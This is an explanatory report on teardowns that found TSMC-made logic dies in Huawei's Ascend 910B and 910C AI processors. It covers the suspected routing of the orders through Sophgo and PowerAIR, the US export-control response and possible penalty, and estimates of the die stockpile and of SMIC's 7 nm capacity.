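# The TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and what they say about China's chip capacity

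## Huawei's Ascend chips and the TSMC die found inside them

In October 2024, news agencies reported that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study how they are made, had found silicon from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) inside the Ascend 910B, an artificial intelligence (AI) processor from the Chinese company Huawei. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020, and analysts had generally assumed the 910B was made in China.

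### Dies, foundries and export rules

A chip factory builds many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A finished processor, or package, may combine several dies. It has one or more logic dies, which do the computing, and most leading AI processors also have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. Some dies and assembled packages are defective, and the yield is the share that works well enough to sell. Large dies have lower yields because each covers more of the wafer and is more likely to contain a flaw.

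Huawei designs its processors through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and pays foundries to manufacture them. Foundries make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC is the world's largest, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the leading one in mainland China. Both run 7 nm-class processes, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make the whole Ascend 910 series. "7 nm" is the generation's label and doesn't measure any part of the chip.

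In 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled goods or technology without a licence. TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan. In 2020 the US Commerce Department closed this gap by amending the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods that foreign companies produce with US technology. The rule covers chips from TSMC's factories, even if they never enter the United States, because the factories use American equipment and software. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Huawei (Lim, 2024, *TSMC says it will take ‘prompt action to ensure compliance’*). TSMC says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020.

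### The Ascend 910, 910B and 910C

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019, between the Entity List entry and the rule change, and TSMC made it openly. Huawei (2019) called it the world's most powerful AI processor. In a profile of the chip, TechInsights identifies the manufacturing process as TSMC's N7+, a 7 nm-class process, and describes a 456 mm² logic die with a smaller input/output die beside it. Once the rule change took effect, Huawei could no longer supply systems that used the chip.

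The 910B is a redesign of the 910. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) traced it back to technical documents from October 2022. It has fewer AI cores (the repeated blocks that do the arithmetic of neural networks) than the 910, but each core has two vector units instead of one, and the cache that the cores share is six times as large. The 910B is easy to confuse with two variants of the 2019 chip, the "910 B" and the "910 B Pro", which are written with a space.

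The 910C puts two dies of the 910B type into one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's 384-processor computing system, describes two identical logic dies that share eight memory stacks, though it calls the processor "Ascend 910". *AMLA* (2025), a paper on faster attention calculations for the same hardware, gives each die the cache size that CSET had found for the 910B. *StrataCL* (2026) names the 910C and confirms that it has two dies. CSET had seen an early document that listed 50 cores for the 910C and later versions that listed 24, and suspected manufacturing trouble. The two-die design suggests a simpler explanation, that 50 is the total for two dies of 25 cores each and 24 may be the count for a single die.

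The figures below come from TechInsights and CSET for the 910, from CSET for the 910B, and from the three technical papers for the 910C.

| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies per package | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Active AI cores | 30–32 | 20–25 | 24 per die |
| Shared cache | 32 MB | 192 MB | 192 MB per die |
| HBM capacity | 32 GB | 32–64 GB | 64 GB per die |

### The earlier attribution to SMIC

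Until October 2024, outside observers generally accepted that SMIC made the 910B. This fitted what they knew, since Huawei had lost access to TSMC and TechInsights had found a 7 nm-class SMIC die in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023. CSET described the 910B as domestically manufactured, but in its technical notes it said only that the chip "is believed to be" made on SMIC's N+2 process. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* named an earlier SMIC process, N+1. The discrepancy suggests that the attribution was based more on inference than on measurement.

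CSET and Tom's Hardware both took the smaller number of cores as a clue to SMIC's limits. CSET knew how many cores were active but not how large the die was, and it offered two possible explanations. Huawei might have kept a 32-core layout and switched off the cores that SMIC produced with defects, leaving 20 to 25. Or it might have designed a smaller die with fewer cores to fit more dies on each wafer. In CSET's example, removing six cores from the 2019 die would raise the number of dies per wafer from 120 to 131. Tom's Hardware used die shots, which are photographs of the bare silicon, published by an online author named Kurnalsalts. They show about 25 cores on a die of 666 mm², nearly 50% larger than the 910's. Tom's Hardware thought SMIC probably packed transistors less densely than TSMC.

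The photographs count against both of CSET's possibilities, since the die is larger than the old one and does not have 32 cores. The argument from density is also weak. By CSET's own figures, the 910B has an additional 160 MB of cache and a second vector unit in every core, which take up area whichever foundry makes the die. The number of cores was therefore poor evidence of who had made it.

### The teardown of October 2024

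TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card that plugs into a server, and ground down its processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Huawei had published no documentation for the card or the chip.

Analysts identify a die's foundry by exposing its layers, measuring structures that repeat across it, and comparing the results with dies of known origin. TechInsights' account of the Mate 60 Pro lists the main measurements: the spacing of the transistor gates, of the fins (the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current), and of the lowest metal wires. Each foundry's process has its own combination of these dimensions, and the die may have other identifying features. For the 910B, analysts could use a closely related 2019 chip for comparison. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* had already examined that chip, taken from an older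 Atlas 300T card, and attributed it to TSMC's N7+ process.

The identification of the die as TSMC's could conceivably have been wrong. SMIC's N+2 is reputedly a close copy of N7, another of TSMC's 7 nm-class processes, as heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* notes, and in October 2024 heise online listed the possibility that SMIC had copied TSMC more exactly than anyone expected. TSMC's response makes a mistake very unlikely, because the company could check the die against its production records and it reported the matter to the US government instead of disputing the identification.

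TechInsights' finding reached the public through unnamed sources. Taipei Times (2024) dates the release of the analysis to 9 October, but it probably went only to paying subscribers, because Reuters and Bloomberg still described the report as unpublished two weeks later. On 17 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Commerce Department had asked TSMC whether it was making smartphone or AI chips for Huawei. On 22 October Freifeld (2024) reported for Reuters, in *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding*, that TechInsights had warned TSMC before publishing and that TSMC had notified the department a couple of weeks earlier. One of her sources identified the product as the 910B. Another confirmed the teardown but spoke only of what looked like a TSMC chip. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* cited people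 familiar with the teardown, who said that TechInsights had taken apart "at least one" accelerator. TechInsights declined to comment to Reuters or Bloomberg.

Huawei made two statements in reply to Bloomberg, and neither directly denied the finding. The company said that it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the 2020 amendments to the foreign direct product rule took effect. This covers only Huawei's own dealings with TSMC and leaves open whether another company ordered the dies and passed them on. Huawei also said that it "has never launched the 910B chip". This denies only a launch, although Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* took it to mean that the chip does not exist. The 910B had appeared on the Chinese market unannounced in 2023, as The Korea Times' *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain* (2024)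 explains, and a Huawei executive had publicly compared it with Nvidia's A100 in June 2024. Bloomberg's report also mentions an order from the Chinese internet company Baidu for more than 1,000 of them.

### The teardown of the 910C

TechInsights announced on 25 August 2025 that it had obtained a 910C and finished its first analyses for subscribers. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported the main results in early October. TechInsights had examined several samples and concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation of HBM, and came from two South Korean manufacturers, Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another. SK Hynix told Bloomberg that it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it had no business with the entities named in the US rules. Bloomberg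 could not establish when or how Huawei had obtained the memory.

TSMC's response confirmed that the die was its own and linked the 910C samples to the earlier 910B. The company said that the 910C appeared to contain the die "analyzed by this organization in October of 2024", not a more recent or more advanced one. It added, "Shipments and manufacturing of that chip have been halted since then."

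### Whether the dies were old stock

TSMC might have made the dies before the ban, when it could still legally supply Huawei, and Huawei might have stored them. Huawei had done this with another chip. In late 2023 it released the Qingyun L540 laptop, whose processor was so advanced that some observers credited SMIC with a new 5 nm-class process. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* traced the processor to TSMC. The die matched a 2020 Huawei phone processor in its process and wiring layers, and it was packaged in week 35 of 2020. Tom's Hardware pointed out that this week ended on 30 August, about two weeks before TSMC lost the right to supply Huawei.

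Tom's Hardware raised the same possibility for the Ascend dies in October 2024, but doubted that Huawei could have stored enough Ascend 910s to sell more than half a million in a single year. A stronger objection is that the 910B die is 46 per cent larger than the 910 die from 2019, with redesigned cores and far more cache, so Huawei cannot have built 910Bs from leftover 910 dies. But the new layout does not show when TSMC made the die. Huawei could in principle have finished the design early and ordered a supply before September 2020, and Bloomberg noted at the time that it was unclear whether the company had done so.

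TSMC's October 2025 statement removes most of that doubt. If TSMC stopped making the die in October 2024, it had been making it long after the cut-off. This is consistent with TSMC's claim that it has supplied nothing to Huawei since 2020, because its customer of record was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer.

Some commentary has nevertheless placed the 910C's dies before the ban. KevinK's *TechInsights Teardown*, a thread on the chip industry forum SemiWiki, dates them to 2020 in its title. A summary in the thread first puts their manufacture before the ban and then, a few lines later, in October 2024, the month of TechInsights' analysis. Another passage lists the 910C as having 32 cores and 256 teraflops, the specifications of the 2019 chip. The announcement from TechInsights (2025) does not support the early date. The firm said it had received and analysed the 910C, and had analysed the 910B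 the year before, but it gave no date of manufacture for either.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* agrees that TSMC was producing in 2023 and 2024, but argues that it was making the original 910 die. The article also says that the 910C has a single logic die and has "nothing to do with TSMC". The 910C teardown contradicts the TSMC claim, and the CloudMatrix384 paper contradicts the single-die claim.

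### What a few samples can establish

The two teardowns show that Huawei used TSMC dies in both the 910B and the 910C, but not what share of all Ascend processors contained them. Bloomberg reported TSMC dies in "at least some" Ascend processors and said Huawei was working to get more 910Cs from local partners, so dies from TSMC and from a local foundry may have gone into products with the same name.

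Even if only 55 per cent of all 910Cs contained TSMC dies, five packages drawn at random would all contain them about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). TechInsights has not published how many samples it had, and it could not draw them at random from Huawei's output. Packages that reach a foreign laboratory within the same few months may well come from the same production run, so several matching samples may add little evidence beyond the first.

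## How the orders reached TSMC, and how many dies Huawei received

### From Sophgo to Huawei

In a Reuters report that The Edge Malaysia carried on 27 October 2024, two unnamed people said that Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the die in the Ascend 910B, and that TSMC had suspended shipments to the company. The Information had named Sophgo a day earlier. Its two sources made a slightly weaker claim, that the chips TSMC made for Sophgo had "designs similar to those of Huawei's" AI chips, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain, Co-Founder Deny Involvement in Reported US Probe on Huawei* (2024).

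Sophgo was a plausible customer for a large AI die. It designs AI processors, as well as chips based on RISC-V, an open-source processor architecture. Its co-founder Micree Zhan also co-founded Bitmain, the largest designer of bitcoin-mining chips, which already did business with TSMC.

How the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei is the least documented step. Reuters could not determine the route, and The Information did not confirm that Sophgo had supplied Huawei directly. A Taiwanese official told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by Fortune (2024), that TSMC had halted shipments to a customer after its chips reached Huawei, without naming the customer.

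US government documents give only partial evidence that Sophgo diverted TSMC dies to Huawei. The Federal Register notice (2025) that put Sophgo on the Entity List cites a risk of diversion to Huawei as one of its reasons, but that is not a finding that Sophgo had passed dies on. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), called Sophgo Huawei's "front company" and wrote that it had ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them. But he took his figures for the number and value of the dies from Patel, Nishball and Xie's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, so his letter adds little independent evidence.

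Sophgo denied any "direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove this. It also said, in the translation by Sun (2024) in *Sophgo Responds to U.S. Chip Export Restrictions, Denies Business Ties with Huawei*, that the US investigation had nothing to do with "Sophgo and its product". It did not deny that TSMC had cut it off. The denial is hard to reconcile with the dies if they really match, because two companies would not independently design the same layout for such a complex chip. If Sophgo ordered Huawei's die, it must have received the design from Huawei or from someone with access to it.

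TSMC said in October 2024 that it had "proactively communicated" with the Commerce Department and was not aware of being under investigation. By April 2025 its spokesperson, Nina Kao, was saying the company was cooperating with the department.

### Whether the design should have warned TSMC

Apart from the ban on supplying Huawei, US rules required TSMC to get a licence before making certain advanced chips for any customer in China. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, based his criticism of TSMC on this requirement. He told Reuters, in a report republished by Claims Journal as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, that the die was plainly designed for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk of diversion to Huawei. If he is right, Sophgo's denial does not help TSMC, because the order could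 have broken the rules even if Sophgo had kept every die.

TSMC's most likely defence is that it relied on what its customer told it. The controls apply only to chips above certain performance thresholds, and Moolenaar wrote that before 2025 Chinese companies or their fronts "could simply lie" to a foundry about a chip's specifications. The thresholds also changed during the period. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that the October 2022 rules covered only chips with both high processing power and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia legally sold China processors with slower connections until the United States tightened the rules a year later. An early order from Sophgo might have been allowed for the same reason.

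Still, a foundry has the full layout of every die it makes, and an engineer who examined this one would probably have recognised it as an AI processor from its repeated cores. TSMC had made the original Ascend 910, but Huawei had since redesigned the cores, so recognising the die as Huawei's would have been harder. What Sophgo told TSMC about the die is not public.

### PowerAIR and other possible intermediaries

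CSIS wrote that Huawei had used "shell companies" but did not name them. Press reports have named Sophgo and one other company, PowerAIR of Singapore. Three people told the South China Morning Post that TSMC had dropped PowerAIR after the teardown led it to review its customers (Che, 2025, *TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor*). PowerAIR had no website, and the newspaper could find no telephone number or email address for it. It had registered in September 2023, with an office in a Singapore skyscraper, and listed engineering design and consultancy as its main activities. Days after the article appeared, the US government added PowerAIR and Sophgo to the Entity List in the same notice.

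PowerAIR fits the description of a shell company better than Sophgo, which occupies a large space in a Beijing technology park and has products of its own. But PowerAIR was probably founded too late to have ordered the first dies, since the 910B was already on the Chinese market in 2023. None of the reports gives the number of dies it ordered, if any.

SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei kept using intermediaries after TSMC dropped Sophgo. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour that another company was still passing TSMC wafers to Huawei, but said they could not verify it. In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that they believe TSMC makes the switches that connect the processors in Huawei's large AI systems. They also believe it makes Huawei's data-centre CPU, which they say uses TSMC's more advanced 5 nm process. They refer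 to "ample evidence" that Huawei still uses shell companies but do not present it. A teardown of the CPU could show whether TSMC made it, but not who placed the order.

### The US response

TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo in October 2024, around the time it notified the US government. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and other customers that it would stop making their most advanced chips on 13 November, according to *Further Chip Restrictions on China*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. TSMC could resume only with explicit US permission for each customer. One of Che's sources said that TSMC's closer scrutiny also affected the Chinese AI chip start-ups Enflame, MetaX and Iluvatar Corex.

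On 15 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, announced that it was adding 16 entities, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. It also introduced the Foundry Rule, officially *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made on a 14/16 nm or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip and needs a licence, wherever the customer is. There are exceptions, notably for approved designers. Foundries must also vet designers with a standard form and send the bureau quarterly reports. CSIS expected the rule to make shell companies far less useful to Huawei, but warned that an approved designer might be tempted to order on Huawei's behalf.

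The Foundry Rule took its worldwide licence requirement from another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this had removed the requirement and reopened the route that Huawei had used. Moolenaar saw only an ambiguity that the bureau should clear up, and wrote that TSMC and other foundries had, to his knowledge, kept to the rule. A bipartisan pair of senators had already asked for tighter rules on foundries in June, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

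Under a new interim rule in November 2026, foundries could no longer judge a design's performance by the customer's own specifications. TSMC reportedly responded by pausing shipments of 16 nm and 14 nm chips to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

### The possible penalty

Reuters reported on 8 April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Its two unnamed sources said the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. The Commerce Department had not yet taken public action. It normally begins such cases with a "proposed charging letter", which sets out the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond.

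Some later accounts presented the possible fine as a fact. Eight days after the Reuters report, Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion" and called this only twice its profit from the sales. But the $500 million they counted as profit was the price of the wafers, so TSMC's profit would have been lower.

The case still appears to be open in late 2026. In February, *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) described the company's fine of about $252 million as the second-highest the bureau had ever imposed. Seagate, a maker of hard disk drives, had paid $300 million in 2023, so the Applied Materials fine would have ranked third if TSMC had already been fined $1 billion. In August Moolenaar wrote that TSMC "now faces a potential $1 billion penalty". A 16 November statement on chip smuggling by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026)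 reviewed recent enforcement without mentioning TSMC.

Past settlements suggest that the fine could be well below the legal maximum. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, paid the maximum for its shipments to SMIC, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). But Seagate and the German engineering company Bosch paid much smaller shares for sales to Huawei (Bosch figures from Morales, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty*, 2026). The last column applies each ratio to $500 million of wafers.

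| Company | Value of sales | Penalty | Penalty as share of sales | Same share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | over $1.1 billion | $300 million | about 27% | about $136 million |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million | $252 million | 200% | $1 billion |
| Bosch, 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | 50% | $250 million |

### Estimates of the stockpile

CSIS published the lowest of the main estimates, more than 2 million Ascend 910B logic dies. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made these dies and that Huawei had all of them, a claim CSIS qualified with "if true". The estimate is often credited to others. In April 2025, Heim told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million later that month, and SemiAnalysis raised this to "more than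 2.9M" in September.

These estimates may not be independent. The CSIS report thanks Heim for his comments on drafts. Heim and SemiAnalysis published almost the same number eight days apart without showing how they reached it, so they may have had a common source. Members of Congress have since written of "millions" of dies, but Moolenaar cites SemiAnalysis and Warren cites Reuters.

The estimates are compatible, since 2.9 million is "more than 2 million." The officials may have given CSIS a cautious minimum or an earlier count. TSMC's shipping records could settle the number. A charging letter would also help, because it usually gives the dates and value of the sales.

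### From dies to finished processors

Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived assembly. Each 910C contains two logic dies, so the number of working processors is half the number of dies, multiplied by 0.75.

| Estimate | Dies | 910Cs with no losses | 910Cs at 75% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | more than 2 million | 1 million | 750,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | about 1.09 million |
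| Heim | nearly 3 million | nearly 1.5 million | about 1.1 million |

The often-repeated figure of a million 910Cs, which comes from CSIS's estimate, leaves out packaging losses. With 2.9 million dies, each five-percentage-point change in packaging yield changes the total by 72,500 processors.

Huawei also used some of the dies in the 910B, which needs only one. Patel and colleagues calculated that 2.9 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. That uses every die (0.8 million + 2 × 1.05 million = 2.9 million), so they too allowed for no packaging losses. At a 75 per cent yield, the 2.1 million dies in the 910Cs would produce about 790,000 working chips. CSIS gives no packaging yield for the 910B, which is simpler to assemble.

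### Whether the price fits

SemiAnalysis values Sophgo's wafers at about $500 million. For 2.9 million dies, that is about $172 each. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds roughly 80 dies of this size. TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, but these figures imply a price of about $13,800 per wafer if every die worked, and less if some were defective.

CSIS reports that about 41.5 per cent of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when it moved its AI processors to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. Nvidia's 826 mm² die was larger than Huawei's. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Nvidia's yield implies about 0.11 defects per square centimetre, which would leave about 49 per cent of 910B dies free of defects. A wafer would then contain 39 good dies, which implies a price of about $6,800 per wafer.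 The usable share was probably higher by 2023, because TSMC had spent longer improving the process and Huawei can sell dies with some cores switched off. If 75 per cent of dies were usable, the implied wafer price would be about $10,300.

If Huawei received 2 million dies, the same $500 million works out to $250 per die, and the implied wafer price rises to about $9,800 at the lower yield and $15,000 at the higher one. Without a reliable wafer price, this check can't determine which estimate is closer. SemiAnalysis may also have derived the $500 million from the reported penalty. Before it published the figure, Reuters had reported both the $1 billion penalty and the legal maximum of twice the value of the sales, and $500 million is exactly half of $1 billion.

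## Whether China could have made the dies itself in 2024 and 2025

Without TSMC, Huawei would have had to get all its dies from SMIC. Based on figures published for early 2025, SMIC would have needed its entire 7 nm output for about nine months to make 2.9 million good dies, but it used much of that output for phone chips. Analysts disagree about how quickly SMIC's production improved during 2025.

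### Two readings of the stockpile

Heim argued in March 2025 that sales of Ascend processors overstated what Chinese factories could make, because most, and perhaps all, of the dies came from TSMC. In an August interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Lennart Heim on the Nvidia-Huawei gap* (2025), he expected only 200,000 Ascends that year and saw the TSMC orders as a sign that China was struggling badly to make its own dies.

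At the end of 2025 McGuire added a new argument for this reading in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Huawei's roadmap gives its next processor, the Ascend 950, less processing power than the 910C. McGuire thought this could mean TSMC had made the vast majority, or even all, of the 910B and 910C dies. But the drop could also come from a choice to use smaller dies. The 950 has two of about 400 mm², against two of about 665 mm² in the 910C, and the research institute Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve SMIC's yield. Huawei would have had reason to do that whether SMIC had made the larger dies at low yield or had never made them.

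In September 2025 Patel and colleagues accepted that Huawei's output would have been much lower without the TSMC dies, which in their view sustained its production through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC expanded. But they forecast that by the end of 2025 SMIC would be able to make enough logic dies that memory would limit Ascend production instead. According to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC began increasing 910B production in the third quarter of 2024. If so, SMIC was already making some of the dies before TSMC stopped shipping them.

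CSIS's findings support the first reading for the start of 2025 and the second for where SMIC was heading. Its sources described low yield and modest output, but they also said SMIC had just removed its main bottleneck, a shortage of American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers. SMIC already had plenty of lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. It got the missing tools inside China from two other chip manufacturers, SiEn and Pensun, and from a Huawei factory in Dongguan, in a deal completed in the first quarter of 2025. CSIS concluded that Huawei was probably about to expand Ascend production dramatically.

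On 17 February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told China's leader, Xi Jinping, that recent breakthroughs by Huawei and its partners had eased his worries about the lack of advanced chip production at home. He said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. CSIS suggests that he may have been thinking of the equipment transfer. His remarks fit the second reading, but a target for 2028 is weak evidence of who made the dies in 2024, and Huawei already had the TSMC stockpile when he spoke.

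### SMIC's yield

The most detailed yield figure comes from a single source, who told CSIS that about 16 of the roughly 80 Ascend dies on each SMIC wafer, or 20 per cent, were fully functional. Other dies worked at reduced performance, but the source did not know how many, and Huawei's customers had little interest in them. By the formula used above for Nvidia's dies, a 20 per cent yield on a die this size implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre, a little more than twice TSMC's density in 2020.

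Other reports gave higher figures. In February 2025 the Financial Times put SMIC's yield on AI chips at about 40 per cent. Industry sources told CSIS that the figure was wrong, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted the partly working dies. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) cites Reuters for a 20 per cent yield on the 910C and gives a reported yield of 50 per cent for the 910B.

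Since both processors use the same type of die, the gap between 20 and 50 per cent probably reflects different standards for what counts as usable. Huawei has sold 910Bs with as few as 20 active cores, while each die in a 910C has 24. A die with four faulty cores could therefore be used in a 910B but not in a 910C. That would have made SMIC more useful to Huawei in 2024, when Huawei sold mostly 910Bs, than in 2025, when it was moving to the 910C.

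In May 2025 Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, estimated the yield at about 30 per cent. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) applies this figure to the 910C, but the passage from Rakesh that Saleem quotes in *Huawei Will Likely Sell Over 700,000 Units Of Its Ascend 910 Series* is about yields at SMIC. Rakesh does not explain in that passage how he reached the figure.

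SMIC's yields seem to have improved later in 2025, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. According to an article reposted on SemiWiki, Huawei had raised production since the middle of the year by working with SMIC on its 7 nm yields. Patel and colleagues wrote that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's capacity would soon be enough for more than a million Ascend dies. If they meant a million a year, SMIC would need a yield of about 26 per cent even if it used 9 per cent of the capacity they forecast for the end of 2025. So they seem to have assumed a yield closer to Mizuho's figure than to the one CSIS was given.

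### Wafers and the competition from phone chips

CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm output at 20,000 wafers a month, all from one plant in Shanghai. Patel and colleagues forecast 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, an estimate they called conservative. The two figures don't conflict, because the CSIS figure describes output around the start of 2025, while the forecast is for the end of the year and includes any production more advanced than 7 nm. CSIS had heard of a higher target, 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm alone by the end of 2025, but was unsure how SMIC would fit so much production into the plant.

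Neither source shows that SMIC reached these levels. In July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) still described SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design. This suggests that SMIC did not soon have capacity to spare. Huawei itself may still have had enough, since industry sources told CSIS that it had more leverage over SMIC than any other customer.

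Huawei also needed SMIC's 7 nm wafers for its phones, laptops, servers and telecoms equipment. Phone processors made better use of these wafers because they are much smaller than Ascend dies, and CSIS put SMIC's yield on phone processors at 50 to 70 per cent. According to Patel and colleagues, this is why SMIC gave only a relatively low share of its capacity to Ascend dies.

That division was partly a commercial choice. Other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, could still have their processors made at TSMC, so Patel and colleagues saw no strategic need for Huawei to use scarce domestic wafers on phones. Huawei could have made more Ascend dies at SMIC if it had been willing to sell fewer phones. The TSMC dies let it avoid much of that trade-off. They may also have slowed SMIC's progress, because engineers improve yields partly through practice and SMIC had less reason to practise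 on large dies.

### How long SMIC would have needed

At 20,000 wafers a month and 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC could have made 320,000 good Ascend dies a month, or 2.9 million in about nine months. The table repeats the calculation for Mizuho's yield and for the higher wafer forecast. No source gives the share of wafers that went to Ascend dies, so the last column uses one quarter as an illustration.

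| Wafers a month | Yield | Good dies a month | Months to make 2.9 million, using all wafers | Months, using a quarter of wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20% | 320,000 | 9 | 36 |
| 20,000 | 30% | 480,000 | 6 | 24 |
| 45,000 | 20% | 720,000 | 4 | 16 |
| 45,000 | 30% | 1,080,000 | 2.7 | 11 |

At the rates for early 2025, SMIC would have had to give Ascend dies a large part of its 7 nm output to replace the stockpile within two years. At the rates forecast for the end of 2025, it could have done so in under a year with a quarter of its wafers. Much of the disagreement between the two readings is about when, or whether, SMIC's rates rose from those in the first row of the table towards those in the last.

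Patel and colleagues overstated the output when they wrote that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers would produce at most 1.6 million working dies. They may have meant millions a year, since 320,000 good dies a month comes to about 3.8 million a year.

They also expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That would take about 2.5 million good dies before any packaging losses, or 13,000 wafers a month at a 20 per cent yield. SMIC might have managed this as it expanded, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of their article. That many wafers would have taken far more than the low share of SMIC's capacity that the article describes for much of the year. The dies would also have been more than enough for every Ascend they expected Huawei to ship in 2025,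 so Huawei would hardly have needed TSMC's. The figure may include dies from both SMIC and TSMC.

### Estimates of Ascend output

Huawei doesn't publish its Ascend output. Epoch AI compared estimates from SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein and several news organisations, then chose its own best figures.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000, mostly 910Bs | 805,000, of which 653,000 are 910Cs |
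| Bernstein | 450,000 910Bs | 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs |
| Mizuho | – | more than 700,000 |
| Financial Times | 200,000 910Bs | – |
| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | about 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs | about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs |

The estimates for 2025 differ mainly over the 910C. Epoch AI preferred the SemiAnalysis figure because it came with much more detail, so Epoch AI's total does not independently confirm that figure. The Wall Street Journal had separately reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025).

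McGuire used lower numbers. He treated 400,000 as the highest public estimate for 2025 and wrote that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished processors that year because of a memory shortage. He seems to have confused SemiAnalysis's estimates for 2025 and 2026, since its September article, by Patel and colleagues, gave 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026.

### The official estimate of 200,000

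The US government's estimate for 2025 was far lower than most of these, at 200,000 or fewer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the figure first, in early June 2025, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, repeated it before a House subcommittee on 12 June. Sources credit one or the other. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) named Kessler, as did the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) in a July letter. In August the committee's chairman, Moolenaar, attributed the projection to Lutnick's testimony before the Senate Appropriations Committee.

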